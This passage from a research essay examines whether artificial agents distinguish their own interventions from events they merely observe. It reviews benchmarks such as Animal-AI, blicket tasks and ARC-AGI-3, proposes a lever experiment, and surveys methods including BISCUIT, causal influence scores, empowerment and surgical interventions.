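|---|---|---|
| Pursues only immediate goals | Which action is best now | Nothing requires it to do more |
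| Trained by a model-free method on one task in one environment | The value of its movements | Probably |
| Achieves many long goals in one environment | How likely each movement is to lead to each state | Uncertain, since it may not know how things that change together affect each other |
| Copes with a very wide range of changes to its environment | A causal model of whatever affects its reward | Probably not, if it uses the model to choose its own actions |
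| The networks of Dasgupta and colleagues | The effects of setting each variable | No, but the designers supplied the interventions |

Torresan and Baltieri's conclusion is therefore reasonable for the simplest agents, including many that have learned a single skill such as knocking down fruit. It is too strong for reinforcement learning in general, because a training method doesn't determine what a network ends up representing. Agents trained on many different tasks come closer to the theorems' assumptions than agents with one skill, although no practical training could cover every mixture of local interventions. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model, so awareness of intervening may also be partial. For example, a robot could represent its effect on doors and drawers, which its training varied constantly, but swing a stick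 without representing the effect of doing so.

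## How current artificial agents perform when they must intervene

A robot that has learned how its movements affect drawers but swings a stick out of habit would pass some tests of intervention and fail others. A good test should require the agent to change one thing in order to affect another, without having practised the exact movements beforehand. Researchers also need a control in which the same event happens twice, once by itself and once because of the agent, to learn whether the agent treats its own actions as interventions. Some tests that current systems have completely solved lack this control.

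### Moving objects in a simulated arena

Animal-AI is a simulated arena in which researchers recreate experiments from animal psychology. The agent is a ball that rolls around a square floor looking for green and yellow balls, which serve as food. The tasks come in ten levels. In Level 10, the agent can get the food only by moving something else, such as a block, as in the trap-tube task.

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 programs from a 2019 competition, most of them trained by reinforcement learning. The programs' developers knew which objects could appear but not what the tasks would be. Over 40 tasks, the children earned an average of 61 per cent of the available points and the programs 34 per cent. The two groups did about equally well at simply finding food. Both did badly on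 Level 10, though a randomly chosen child would have beaten a randomly chosen program about three times out of four.

In one task, which is very close to the stick example, the agent has to knock a green ball off a post by pushing a box. The average child and the two best programs all did poorly. But a six-year-old surely knows that bumping a post can make things fall off it. The children's results were related to their experience with video games and not clearly to their age, so some of them probably had trouble with the controls.

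An agent's success can also be misleading. The competition's winner had received extra reward in training for moving upwards, so it sought out ramps and could reach food at the top of one without representing what ramps are for. The programs also scored very differently on two similar food-finding tasks when one had unusually coloured walls, floor and ceiling, which suggests that they relied on irrelevant features.

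Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave the same 40 tasks to three language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models wrote short scripts of moves and turns, and saw one picture after each script. They managed some of the easiest tasks, had almost no success on Level 10 and did worse than the children overall. Many attempts just missed the food, and a model that turned right around in one script didn't see anything it had turned past. Clumsy control therefore explains some of the failures. All three models are long out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models could do.

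A high score on Level 10 would be good evidence of intervening if the agent had never trained on similar tasks. Otherwise, it could have learned "push the block, get the food" as a single unit. The levels also include no comparison between a block the agent pushes and one that moves by itself.

CausalWorld, a simulator released in 2020, has a three-fingered robot that pushes and stacks blocks. In CausalWorld, "intervention" often means that the researcher changes something, such as a block's mass or size, to test whether the trained robot still copes. In the first experiments, whether it did depended heavily on which properties had varied in training. A robot that copes with many such changes probably has some causal knowledge, by Richens and Everitt's argument. But the robot mostly moves the blocks directly with its fingers, so it could do well through action alone.

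### Robots that rely on the background

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into motor commands. These models learn largely from recorded demonstrations, which can be confounded. Suppose a laboratory filmed all its demonstrations of opening a drawer in front of a red wall and all those of closing one in front of a white wall. The wall's color then predicts the movement perfectly, because the laboratory's filming plan determined both. A robot that has learned this correlation may open a drawer in front of a red wall even when told to close it.

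In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) found that such shortcuts are common, but that some models are much more prone to them, depending on the vision-language network they are built on. Information about irrelevant visual features enters a model's representation of the action in its early layers. Models differ in how far their later layers use the instruction to correct this.

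Changes in visual appearance still cause many failures. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to ignore incidental visual features and tested it on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that includes such changes. The policy succeeded 69.1 per cent of the time, compared with 57.7 per cent for the best alternative.

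A robot that ignores the wall has passed only a preliminary test, because it may still be grabbing and placing things directly, as an animal does when it climbs for fruit. A more informative test would take away the hook the robot trained with and leave it a bent pipe and a piece of cloth in the hook's colour. A robot that chose the pipe on its first attempt would probably represent what the hook did, and not just which movements to make with it.

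### Finding out which objects run a machine

Tasks presented as text don't require language models to steer a body. In a "blicket" task, the learner must find out which objects activate a machine. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) used four objects, two of which affected the machine. Either of the two could turn it on under a disjunctive rule, while a conjunctive rule required both. The learner could test any combination and stop at any time, and then had to name the objects that affected the machine and the rule.

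Conjunctive rules take longer to find than disjunctive ones. Suppose the learner knows that exactly two of the four objects matter. There are six possible pairs and two possible rules, so there are 12 hypotheses. If object A turns the machine on by itself, the rule must be disjunctive and A must be one of the pair, which leaves three hypotheses. Under a conjunctive rule, no single object turns the machine on. Testing A, B and C separately would then rule out every disjunctive hypothesis but leave all six conjunctive ones, so the learner would still have to test combinations.

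Samiei and colleagues counted how often each learner got both the objects and the rule right:

| Learner | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
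| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally do worse than the top humans on conjunctive rules. But they defined the top humans as those who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did considerably better than the average adult, and it is no longer a leading model.

A learner couldn't get these scores by relying on a stored link between one object and the machine, because the right pair varies from trial to trial. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier reinforcement-learning agents that failed for this reason. They learned the causal structures they met in training but could not handle new ones. But a learner could get these scores without choosing its tests well, since there are only 15 combinations of one or more objects, and GPT-5 used about ten tests on average when it solved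 a conjunctive problem. The designers also supplied the interventions, as with Dasgupta and colleagues' networks, since a command to add an object changes exactly one variable.

*Failing to Falsify* (2026) makes a model's choice of tests easier to judge by requiring it to state its current hypothesis before it experiments. Its version of the task has 45 turns that alternate between guesses and tests. Suppose a model guesses that only A matters. Testing A and B together is weak evidence for this, because the machine would also turn on if only B mattered or if it needed both. Testing A alone is better, because the machine would stay off in either of those cases.

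Samiei and colleagues compared producing events with observing the same events, but only in people. One group chose their own tests, and each member of a second group watched all the tests and results of someone in the first. With a conjunctive rule, 69 per cent of those who chose their tests identified the right objects, compared with 45 per cent of those who watched. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests, and only 12 per cent of them succeeded. They may have connected those results with the tests they had proposed.

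This comparison measures how much choosing one's own tests helps, but it doesn't show whether people treat their own actions as interventions. No hidden fact influenced both the choice of objects and the machine, so an ideal learner would have learned as much from watching a test as from performing it. Samiei and colleagues also write that language models do not consistently gain from choosing their own interventions, but they never had the models watch instead, so their results can't establish this.

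### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games, gives the agent much less help. The player must discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. When *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the test in March, leading AI systems scored under 1 per cent.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September the model had reached 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on one adapted to it. GPT-6.2 reached 100 per cent in November, according to ARC Prize's results table, which lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent. Some other recent models remain below 6 per cent.

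The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, the model carries forward notes that it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the standard setup. The older GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with these two settings, so part of the apparent inability to work out mechanisms was a memory problem. An agent also needs memory to recognise a tone that it produced.

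Brute force can't explain the best scores, because on the adapted setup GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. In one game, it noted the screen coordinates of the control for each operation, such as rotating a part. In separate notes, it planned the order in which to extend and retract several parts. It thus distinguished the command from the change it would make, and that change from the goal, two distinctions that a fused representation doesn't make. When it could also run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to check its predictions in another game against what happened.

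This is strong evidence that the model can plan interventions in an unfamiliar environment, but weaker evidence that it distinguishes seeing from doing. Like Schulte and Poupart, *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) notes that seeing and doing lead to the same predictions if an agent sees the full state and nothing hidden influences both its action and the outcome. ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic, and a player's choices usually depend only on what it has seen. An agent that confused seeing with doing might therefore still get a perfect score, unless a game included something like the barometer.

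*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) collects comments from people who think aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3. A person who says "that moved when I clicked" is attributing the movement to their own action. Researchers could look for similar remarks in a model's notes to compare how people and models reach their conclusions.

### Yu and Inamura's proposed evaluation

Yu and Inamura (2026), in *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence*, argue that counting completed tasks is not enough to evaluate an embodied agent. They propose six criteria and give formulas for the first four, but haven't yet tried the criteria on any agent.

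| Criterion | What researchers would measure |
|---|---|
| Causal intervention robustness | How often the agent's prediction of an action's result is close enough to what happens |
| Counterfactual accuracy | How far its predictions for actions it didn't take are from what would have happened |
| Failure utilisation | How much its causal model improves per failure |
| Long-horizon causal consistency | How much its estimates of unobserved influences change over time |
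| Self-modification stability | Whether updating itself improves or damages its causal model |
| Cross-platform transfer robustness | Whether its causal knowledge carries over to other bodies, sensors and surroundings |

Counterfactual accuracy is probably the most useful of these. Suppose a robot swings a stick at some fruit during a gust of wind, and the fruit falls. Researchers can rerun the scene in a simulator with the same gust but no swing, and check whether the robot correctly predicted the result. To predict correctly and consistently, the robot has to separate the effect of its swing from the effect of the wind.

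The first criterion is easier to satisfy without awareness. A robot that links swings directly to fallen fruit could predict the result of almost every swing without representing the branch. The fourth has a different problem. It adds up the differences between the agent's earlier and later estimates:

Σ D(P_t(U) ‖ P_{t+k}(U))

U stands for the unobserved influences, P_t(U) is the agent's estimate of their probabilities at time t, and D is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. An agent gets a perfect score of 0 if it never changes its estimate, so correcting a bad estimate worsens its score.

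Yu and Inamura define intervention awareness as the ability to distinguish P(s′ | s, a) from P(s′ | s, do(a)). This distinction is useful for an agent that learns from other people's recordings, but the two probabilities are equal for an agent that learns online and observes everything that influences its choices. Because a is just the agent's own output, even an agent that only acts could meet this definition.

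None of the six criteria compares an event the agent observes with the same event when the agent produces it. However, Yu and Inamura list a closely related problem for future research: how an agent can tell whether a change came from itself, another agent or something else.

### A machine version of the rat experiment

The rat experiment included that comparison, but the rats that pressed a lever and the rats that only heard the tone also differed in their location and recent behaviour. A simulator can remove these differences. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) provides a customisable arena and agents to test, including hand-coded, model-free and model-based ones. Its agents perceive the arena mainly through images, so a flashing panel could replace the tone.

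The experiment could have three stages:

1. **Watching.** A light comes on in half of all trials, followed by a tone and food. Food is worth 1, and walking to the tray costs 0.6. There are no levers. A second group of agents has the same experience except that the tone comes first, then the light, then food.
2. **Lever practice.** The researcher covers the light, removes the food tray and adds two levers. The red lever always sounds the tone, whether or not the light is on. The blue lever does nothing.
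3. **Test.** The tray returns and the light stays covered. The researcher makes two copies of each trained agent. One copy has only the red lever, and its press sounds the tone. The other has only the blue lever, in the same place, and the tone sounds by itself just after a press.

Both copies have pressed a lever in the same place and heard the same sound. If pressing simply gets in the way of visiting the tray, it should do so equally for both. The researcher records whether each copy walks to the tray after its first tone, before that copy can learn from the result.

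For agents that learned that the light causes both the tone and the food, a tone after a blue press shows that the light is on, so walking is worth 0.4, as in the original box. A tone after a red press is no evidence about the light, so walking is worth −0.1 and these agents should stay put. For agents that learned that the tone leads to the light and then to food, walking is worth 0.4 after either press.

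| Agent | Blue lever, either group | Red lever, light causes tone and food | Red lever, tone leads to food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free, without memory | walks | walks | walks |
| Model-free, with memory | walks | probably walks at first | walks |
| Predictive model without causal structure | walks | uncertain | probably walks |
| Causal model that treats its own presses as observations | walks | walks | walks |
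| Causal model that treats its own presses as interventions | walks | stays | walks |
| Leading language model that remembers its presses | probably walks | probably stays | probably walks |

The predictive model's behavior is hard to forecast because it has never experienced the red lever and the tray together. *Outcome-Aware Agents* predicts that causal structure should help most in such cases, when data are scarce and the agent considers actions unlike those in its training. The first tone matters most because, after enough practice with both present, an ordinary predictive model or a model-free agent with memory could learn to stay put.

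Language models may have read about the rat experiments, so researchers should also test them with unfamiliar objects and events and avoid describing the levers in causal terms. People should take the test too, so that an agent doesn't fail for a mistake that people with the relevant knowledge also make. Voudouris and colleagues point out, for example, that adults sometimes avoid a trap that no longer works, even though they understand that things don't fall upwards.

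A variation could show whether the agent has represented the lever correctly or just ignores every tone that follows its own press. Suppose the red lever works only half the time and the light can still sound the tone. The agent practises with the light uncovered, so it can learn this. In the test, the light is covered again, and the agent presses the lever and hears the tone. If the light is on, the tone was certain, and if the light is off, the tone had a probability of one half. The probability that the light is on is therefore

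0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

Walking to the tray is now worth 2/3 − 0.6, or about 0.07, so the agent should go. An agent that always ignores tones after its own presses would stay where it was.

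## How an intervention-aware agent could be built

To pass the lever test, an agent would have to register the light, the tone and the food as separate things. It would also have to know that its press affects the tone, treat the press as setting the tone from outside, and use this knowledge when deciding whether to walk to the tray. Researchers have built or proposed a component for each of these, mostly separately.

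### Separating the environment into variables

A robot's camera supplies pixels, which don't mark where the branch ends and the fruit begins. Torresan and Baltieri would start with a disentangled representation, an internal code that stores each factor of the environment separately. One number might hold the angle of the branch and another the height of the fruit, so that if only the branch moves, only the first number changes. They call disentanglement weak if the code just separates the factors, and strong if the agent also learns how the factors affect each other over time. With weak disentanglement, an agent could register that the branch is shaking without knowing that shaking brings down fruit.

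Torresan and Baltieri report some evidence that causal representations of the weak kind help agents explore and learn more robustly. It is still unclear how much these representations help an agent work out which of its actions earned a reward.

Methods for strong disentanglement often rely on the fact that most things don't affect most other things. One approach merges states that don't differ in any practical way. Two states belong to the same group if they give the same reward and if every action leads from them to the same groups with the same probabilities. For the agent that opens a glass door by pressing a button, standing on hexagonal or square tiles would fall into one group, so its model would leave out the shape of the tiles. But the grouping depends on the reward, so if the agent later earned rewards for finding hexagonal tiles, its model would have to include the shape again.

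Torresan and Baltieri also describe a system by Wang and colleagues that learns which variables at one moment affect which variables at the next. Its designers supplied the variables, so the system learned only the relations between them. Another system, by Li and colleagues, estimates hidden properties of objects, such as mass and friction, and predicts how a scene would have unfolded from a different starting arrangement.

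Separating factors can go too far, because causal variables often cannot take every combination of values, as Cohen (2022) points out in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*. In a closely spaced row of dominoes, for example, one can't fall toward the next and leave it standing. Researchers often judge a representation by whether they can freely recombine its parts, such as the hair style from one photograph and the facial expression from another. That works for hair and expressions because neither causes the other. But a method that forced the branch and the fruit to vary independently would conflict with the causal link that makes shaking useful.

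An agent that acts has an extra clue about where one variable ends and another begins, because its actions touch some things and leave others alone. BISCUIT, a method by Phillip Lippe and colleagues, uses this clue. Mercier (2025), in *Surgical Interventions for Causal Exploration with LLM-Based Agents*, explains how it works. Let C_t stand for all the causal variables at time t, and R_t for the agent's action. For each variable i, BISCUIT learns an indicator I_i that is 1 if the action touches the variable in the current situation and 0 if it does not. The next state then follows

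P(C_t | C_{t−1}, R_t) = product over all i of P(C_{i,t} | C_{t−1}, I_{i,t})

The action can affect a variable only through that variable's indicator. BISCUIT learns the variables, the indicators and the probabilities together, by predicting the next camera image from the last image and the action. If one movement touches only the branch and another only the fruit, the differing indicator patterns show that the branch and the fruit are separate variables.

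BISCUIT is guaranteed to find the true variables only under several assumptions. Any two variables must sometimes be acted on separately, because BISCUIT would otherwise treat them as one. Effects must take at least one time step, so the camera must be fast enough to catch the branch shaking before the fruit falls. The variables' behavior must also vary enough across interactions or over time. Finally, every state must produce a different image, so the guarantee does not apply to the lever test once the researcher covers the light.

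BISCUIT's indicators come close to what intervention awareness requires, because they mark which variables an action targets. But an indicator of 1 doesn't show whether the action overrides the variable's usual causes or adds to them. For example, the indicator would be 1 both for pushing a branch and for clamping it, although only the clamp stops the wind from moving the branch.

### Learning what one's actions can change

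What an agent can affect also changes from moment to moment. A robot arm can move a block only when the block is within reach. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with a score for each object j in each state s:

C_j(s) = average over actions a of D( P(S′_j | s, a) ‖ P(S′_j | s) )

S′_j is the object's next state, and D measures how far apart two probability distributions over that state are. The first is predicted knowing the agent's action, and the second without knowing it. If knowing the action makes no difference, the score is 0.

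Suppose the arm picks one of four actions at random. When the block is in reach, one action moves it and the other three don't. Someone who doesn't know the action gives the block a 1/4 chance of moving. Learning that the arm took the moving action gives log₂(4) = 2 bits of information, and learning that it took one of the others gives log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. The score is therefore (2 + 3 × 0.42) / 4, or about 0.81 bits.

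| Situation | Uncertainty about the block | Influence score |
|---|---|---|
| Out of reach on a still table | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| In reach, and one action in four moves it | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Out of reach on a table that moves it half the time | 1 bit | 0 bits |

An agent that looked only for uncertainty would be most interested in the block on the moving table, over which it has no control.

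In practice, a neural network learns to predict the object's next position from the state and the action, and the program compares its predictions for 64 random actions. Seitzer and colleagues tested the score on a simulated arm that picks up an object and moves it. The score's average precision in detecting influence was 0.96, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for uncertainty alone and 0.77 for a signal that the arm was touching the object. The researchers had to approximate the correct answers from how far the arm could move in one step.

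The score also speeds up learning. When its only reward was for having influence, an arm learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. When the researchers added the score to the task reward, the arm reached a 60 per cent success rate four times faster than without it. It also helped to replay episodes more often in training if the arm had more influence in them, even on a task in which a rotating table moved the object by itself.

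The score shows when the agent could make a difference, but not whether a particular movement did. Seitzer and colleagues acknowledge the odd result that an arm next to the block still counts as having influence when it moves away, because another action would have moved the block.

Its more serious limits are that the designers must supply the variables and the agent must see the whole state. It also covers only what the agent affects within one step. Seitzer and colleagues name influence between objects as the next problem to solve, because indirect effects depend on it. Until that problem is solved, an agent could learn that its stick moves the branch without learning that the branch moves the fruit.

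### Separating one's own effects from the wind's

An agent near a branch on a windy day must also distinguish movement it causes by shaking the branch from movement caused by the wind. The biologist Erich von Holst gave a similar example in 1954. Someone shaking a branch and someone resting a hand on a branch in the wind feel movement through the same receptors, but only the first person caused it.

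Experiments on flies suggest how an animal might distinguish movement it causes from movement imposed on it. A fly inside a rotating striped cylinder turns to compensate. When the fly turns on its own in a still cylinder, the stripes sweep across its eyes in much the same way, but it doesn't try to correct the movement. If experimenters twist its head by 180 degrees, which swaps the positions of its eyes, the fly overcorrects and spins when it starts to turn. The usual explanation is that the fly predicts what it will see as a result of its own movement and reacts only to the rest, and that swapping its eyes gives the prediction the wrong sign.

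An agent only ever experiences its own effects mixed with everything else, which makes it hard to learn to predict those effects alone. In an earlier robotics project, a two-legged robot learned to predict the results of its movements on flat ground. Its model treated the pull of gravity as one of the robot's own effects, so it would fail on Mars.

Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, propose that the agent compare each action with doing nothing:

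self-caused change = E[X′ | x, do(a)] − E[X′ | x, do(nothing)]

Here x is what the agent observes now, X′ is what it observes next, and E is the expected value. If the wind alone would move a branch 2 centimetres and the branch moves 5 centimetres when the agent pushes it, the agent causes 3 centimetres of the movement. If the agent holds the branch still, it causes −2 centimetres of movement, which cancels the wind. By this method, an agent can have an effect even when nothing visibly moves, as in the earlier case of someone holding a door open against the wind.

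A single network learns both parts by predicting the total change after each action, including the action of doing nothing. Wilkins and Stathis tested this in three simulated environments. In a game where a chicken crosses a road, the network separated the chicken's movement from that of the cars without labels showing which pixels were the chicken. In a pole-balancing task, it correctly treated gravity as an outside influence. In the third, the agent turned its view while standing on a rotating platform, and the network estimated both rotations even when they cancelled out. Wilkins and Stathis had made this easier by having the platform's colour show which way it would turn next.

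The method partially answers Ortega's open question of how an agent could learn which events to mark as its own, but it works with averages. Suppose the covered light would sound the tone half the time anyway. Pressing the red lever raises the probability of a tone from 0.5 to 1, so the method attributes half a tone, on average, to each press. It can't determine whether a particular tone would have sounded without the press. To infer anything about the light, the agent also has to know how the press and the light combine to produce the tone.

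Somebody must also decide what counts as doing nothing. This is easy in a video game, where the player can leave the controls alone, but harder for a hovering drone, which falls if it switches off its motors. The method covers only the next observation, so it misses delayed effects. Wilkins and Stathis suggest handling these by comparing an action followed by several steps of doing nothing with doing nothing throughout, but they haven't tested this.

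### Seeking control

An agent could also look for things it can control, even before it has any use for them. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a measure of such control, called empowerment, in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of action could carry about what happens next:

empowerment(s) = maximum over policies of I(A; S′ | s)

I(A; S′ | s) is the average number of bits that knowing the action reveals about the next state. Seitzer and colleagues' score is a lower bound on this quantity, computed for one object at a time. Scoring objects separately is useful because an agent could have high empowerment over its surroundings as a whole just by being able to wave its arm.

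*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen et al., 2025) illustrates empowerment with lights. A dimmer dial gives more control than an ordinary switch, while a dial that sets the brightness at random gives less than either. If both dials have eight levels, the reliable one has an empowerment of log₂(8) = 3 bits, the switch has 1 bit and the random dial has 0. An agent that sought only novelty might prefer the random dial. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, because such agents can get stuck watching static.

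Yiu and colleagues argue that empowerment and causal learning go together, because a cause is something one can change in order to change something else. Some of their evidence comes from babies. In a classic experiment, researchers tied a ribbon from a mobile to the foot of a three-month-old, so that kicking moved the mobile. Later work found that babies alternate between kicking and lying still. The mobile moves less as a result, but this shows the baby what kicking does compared with doing nothing. Wilkins and Stathis built the same comparison into their network.

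In the first of two new experiments, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three machines that turned one star into another. One machine always produced the same size of star, another produced a large, medium or small star depending on the slot used, and the third produced sizes at random. The researchers then added an extra-small slot to each machine and asked for an extra-small star. Forty-six per cent of children and 81 per cent of adults correctly chose the slot on the machine whose slots controlled size, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Many participants also transferred what they had learned to hats and to the brightness of light bulbs.

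These tasks show that people can recognise and use a controllable machine, but not that they value control for its own sake, because anyone who wants an extra-small star has a reason to avoid a random machine. A better test is to ask people which machine they would keep to play with. When asked this, 59 per cent of adults still chose the machine that was both variable and controllable, but the children's choices were spread about evenly over all three machines.

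The second experiment is closer to the problem of finding variables. Each machine changed the size and brightness of stars, but its slots controlled only one of these, and the other varied at random. When asked for an extra-large star, 46 per cent of children and 63 per cent of adults picked the right one of eight slots. They had worked out which feature responded to their choices and ignored the other, which changed just as much.

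Yiu and colleagues go further, claiming that an agent with an accurate causal model necessarily gains empowerment. This seems too strong, because learning that the moon causes the tides doesn't let anyone control them. The reverse claim, that seeking empowerment leads to a better causal model, is more plausible, but the model may be only implicit. An agent with a fused representation, which links each slot directly to a size of star, would have as much control over these machines as one that understood how they worked. Yiu and colleagues say that the two theories still lack a formal connection.

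### From motor commands to interventions

Even an agent that knows its variables and which of them it can affect may control only motor torques, with no command for "shake the branch". Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio have suggested giving agents an intervention model, a component that links motor commands to changes in particular causal variables. This component would have to work in both directions. After a movement, it would identify which variable the agent had set, and to what value. For example, it might identify the last two seconds of torques as do(S = 1), where S is whether the branch is being shaken. During planning, it would find torques that bring about do(S = 1) from the arm's current position.

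Cohen's theory specifies when a series of motor commands deserves such a label. Reinforcement-learning researchers commonly treat each low-level action as an intervention, but Cohen objects that this isn't very meaningful when the actions are a robot's motor commands. Instead, he treats a whole skill, such as placing a barrier between two dominoes, as one action a. Running the skill turns any state of the world into another state, which gives a function do(a). Afterwards a process runs without interference, for instance when the robot pushes a domino and waits. The outcome is

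outcome(a) = process(do(a)(state))

Take three dominoes in a row. The robot has chosen to push the first, and Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ are 1 if the corresponding domino ends up flat. If the robot does nothing else, all three fall. Three rules fit this result: Y₁ = 1, Y₂ = Y₁ and Y₃ = Y₂. But so do others, such as Y₃ = Y₁ or even Y₁ = Y₃. To find out which rules describe mechanisms, Cohen looks at which ones survive when the robot does something else before the push:

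| What the robot does before the push | Y₁, Y₂, Y₃ | Y₁ = 1 | Y₂ = Y₁ | Y₃ = Y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 1, 1 | holds | holds | holds |
| Cancels the push | 0, 0, 0 | fails | holds | holds |
| Puts a barrier between the first and second | 1, 0, 0 | holds | fails | holds |
| Puts a barrier between the second and third | 1, 1, 0 | holds | holds | fails |
| Puts a barrier between the first and second, but knocks over the third | 1, 0, 1 | holds | fails | fails |

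The rule Y₃ = Y₁ fails with either barrier, so it is less stable than Y₃ = Y₂, which fails only when the robot interferes with the third domino or the gap just before it. An action is a surgical intervention if it replaces exactly one mechanism. The barrier between the first two dominoes replaces Y₂ = Y₁ with Y₂ = 0 and leaves the other rules unchanged. The clumsy version in the last row isn't surgical, even though the barrier ends up in the right place.

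The new rule must also be stable. With the barrier in place, the second domino stays up whether or not the robot cancels the push. At least in the standard causal models that Cohen reconstructs, surgical interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and a later intervention on the same variable overwrites an earlier one. An agent could check its skills for both properties.

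Cohen also defines when the agent's model is accurate. If the robot places a barrier and then describes the state of the dominoes in its model's terms, it should get the same result as if it had described the state first and then placed the barrier in the model. This helps address the circularity that Jørgensen and colleagues found, in which a movement counts as an intervention only if its result fits the model. Cohen's framework labels the skill before anyone sees the result, so a wrong prediction is evidence that the model is wrong or that the agent performed the skill badly, though the agent must still work out which.

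Cohen's account is purely theoretical. It assumes that the agent can perform every action in every state and doesn't act while the process is running. It gives no method for learning the skills or the variables, and Cohen warns that some systems may have no useful description in terms of surgical interventions. Even the dominoes can't be described by a single causal graph, because pushing the last one backwards reverses the arrows.

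Mercier tried to apply the idea in a simulated kitchen, using agents that run on a language model. One agent, Predforge, uses BISCUIT to predict what its planned action will do before carrying it out. Another, Causalforge, looks for surgical interventions. For each candidate, it predicts the result of the planned action with and without carrying out the candidate first. If the candidate changes the result but affects nothing outside the objects involved, Causalforge treats it as surgical. For example, an agent might consider opening a microwave's door before switching it on.

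BISCUIT's predictions were worst in the parts of the scene that mattered most, so Causalforge failed to identify most of the surgical interventions. Predforge gained a modest benefit. The test was demanding in one way, because the agents could pick up a potato separately from its plate, which BISCUIT had never seen in training. But the kitchen was otherwise similar to the one BISCUIT had trained in, so the weak predictions are discouraging.

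### Learning to intervene after watching

A network might also learn the link between movements and interventions without a separate component for it. Lansdell (2020), in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, tested this with a task modelled on the ape that sees the wind shake fruit from a tree. The task takes place in a five-by-five grid room with a button on each of three walls and a door in the fourth. Only one button opens the door in each trial. For 20 steps the agent can only watch a white square bounce around, sometimes hitting the right button. It then controls a grey square for 10 steps, too few to try every button, and earns a reward for reaching the door while it is open.

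Lansdell trained a network with meta-reinforcement learning, the method Dasgupta and colleagues had used to train networks to solve new causal puzzles. Their networks set causal variables directly, but Lansdell's could only move one square at a time. After about 200,000 trials, it usually went to the correct button and then to the door. It wasn't copying the white square, which moved at random and could also move diagonally.

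Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the ape under the tree. The agent saw an event it hadn't caused, and then used its own movements to produce the same event for a purpose. But the white square and the grey square press buttons in the same way, unlike the wind and an arm. The network could succeed with the rule "go to where the white square was when the door opened", which it had 200,000 trials to learn. Lansdell also points out that the task didn't test whether the agent could divide the scene into objects and manipulate them individually.

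The task also contained nothing like the barometer. To test whether an agent distinguishes seeing from doing, one could add a lamp that lights up whenever the door opens and give the agent a switch for the lamp. An agent that used the switch to try to open the door would have learned only that the lit lamp and the open door occur together.

A preliminary experiment bears on that difference. Three flickering points followed one of two patterns. In the first, point 1 triggered point 2, which triggered point 3. In the second, point 1 triggered point 2 and then, one step later, point 3. With suitable settings, the two patterns look identical to an observer. In a version with blurred images, networks that only watched undisturbed points couldn't tell the patterns apart. Networks that activated points themselves, or saw a marker whenever something outside the system activated one, learned to do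 so within a few thousand trials. When the same outside disturbances occurred without a marker, learning took about 50,000 trials. Knowing which changes are interventions can therefore make causal learning much faster, even when the agent could eventually learn without it.

Lansdell suggests another method, which nobody had compared with this one. The agent would first learn which change each of its actions produces. When it saw a change that something else had caused, it would work out which of its own actions could have produced the same change, and then learn as if it had taken that action. For example, an ape that saw the branch shake would think of shaking it with its own arm.

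### Planning and revising the model

Once an agent can translate in both directions, it can plan with interventions first and work out the motor commands later. To get food from the dispenser with the blocked chute, it would search its causal model for changes that lead to food, find do(K = 1) followed by do(B = 1), and only then work out how to clear the chute and press the button. This greatly reduces the search. A robot that chooses among ten commands at each of 50 steps has 10^50 possible sequences, but only 25 if it plans two steps with five skills.

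The agent also needs to notice when its causal model is wrong. Yu and Inamura propose a loop in which the agent acts, observes the result, and infers what outside influences must have affected it. The agent then imagines what a different action would have done under the same influences, measures how inconsistent its model is, and adjusts the model. Imagined trials would save it from carrying out every experiment. Yu and Inamura argue that even a rough simulation can help, because leaving out detail may make a mechanism easier to isolate.

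Suppose a branch really moves by 3 centimetres for each unit of push, plus whatever the wind adds. The robot pushes with one unit and the branch moves by 5 centimetres. With the right model, the robot infers that the wind contributed 2 centimetres, and that without the push the branch would have moved by 2. Yu and Inamura measure the model's error as

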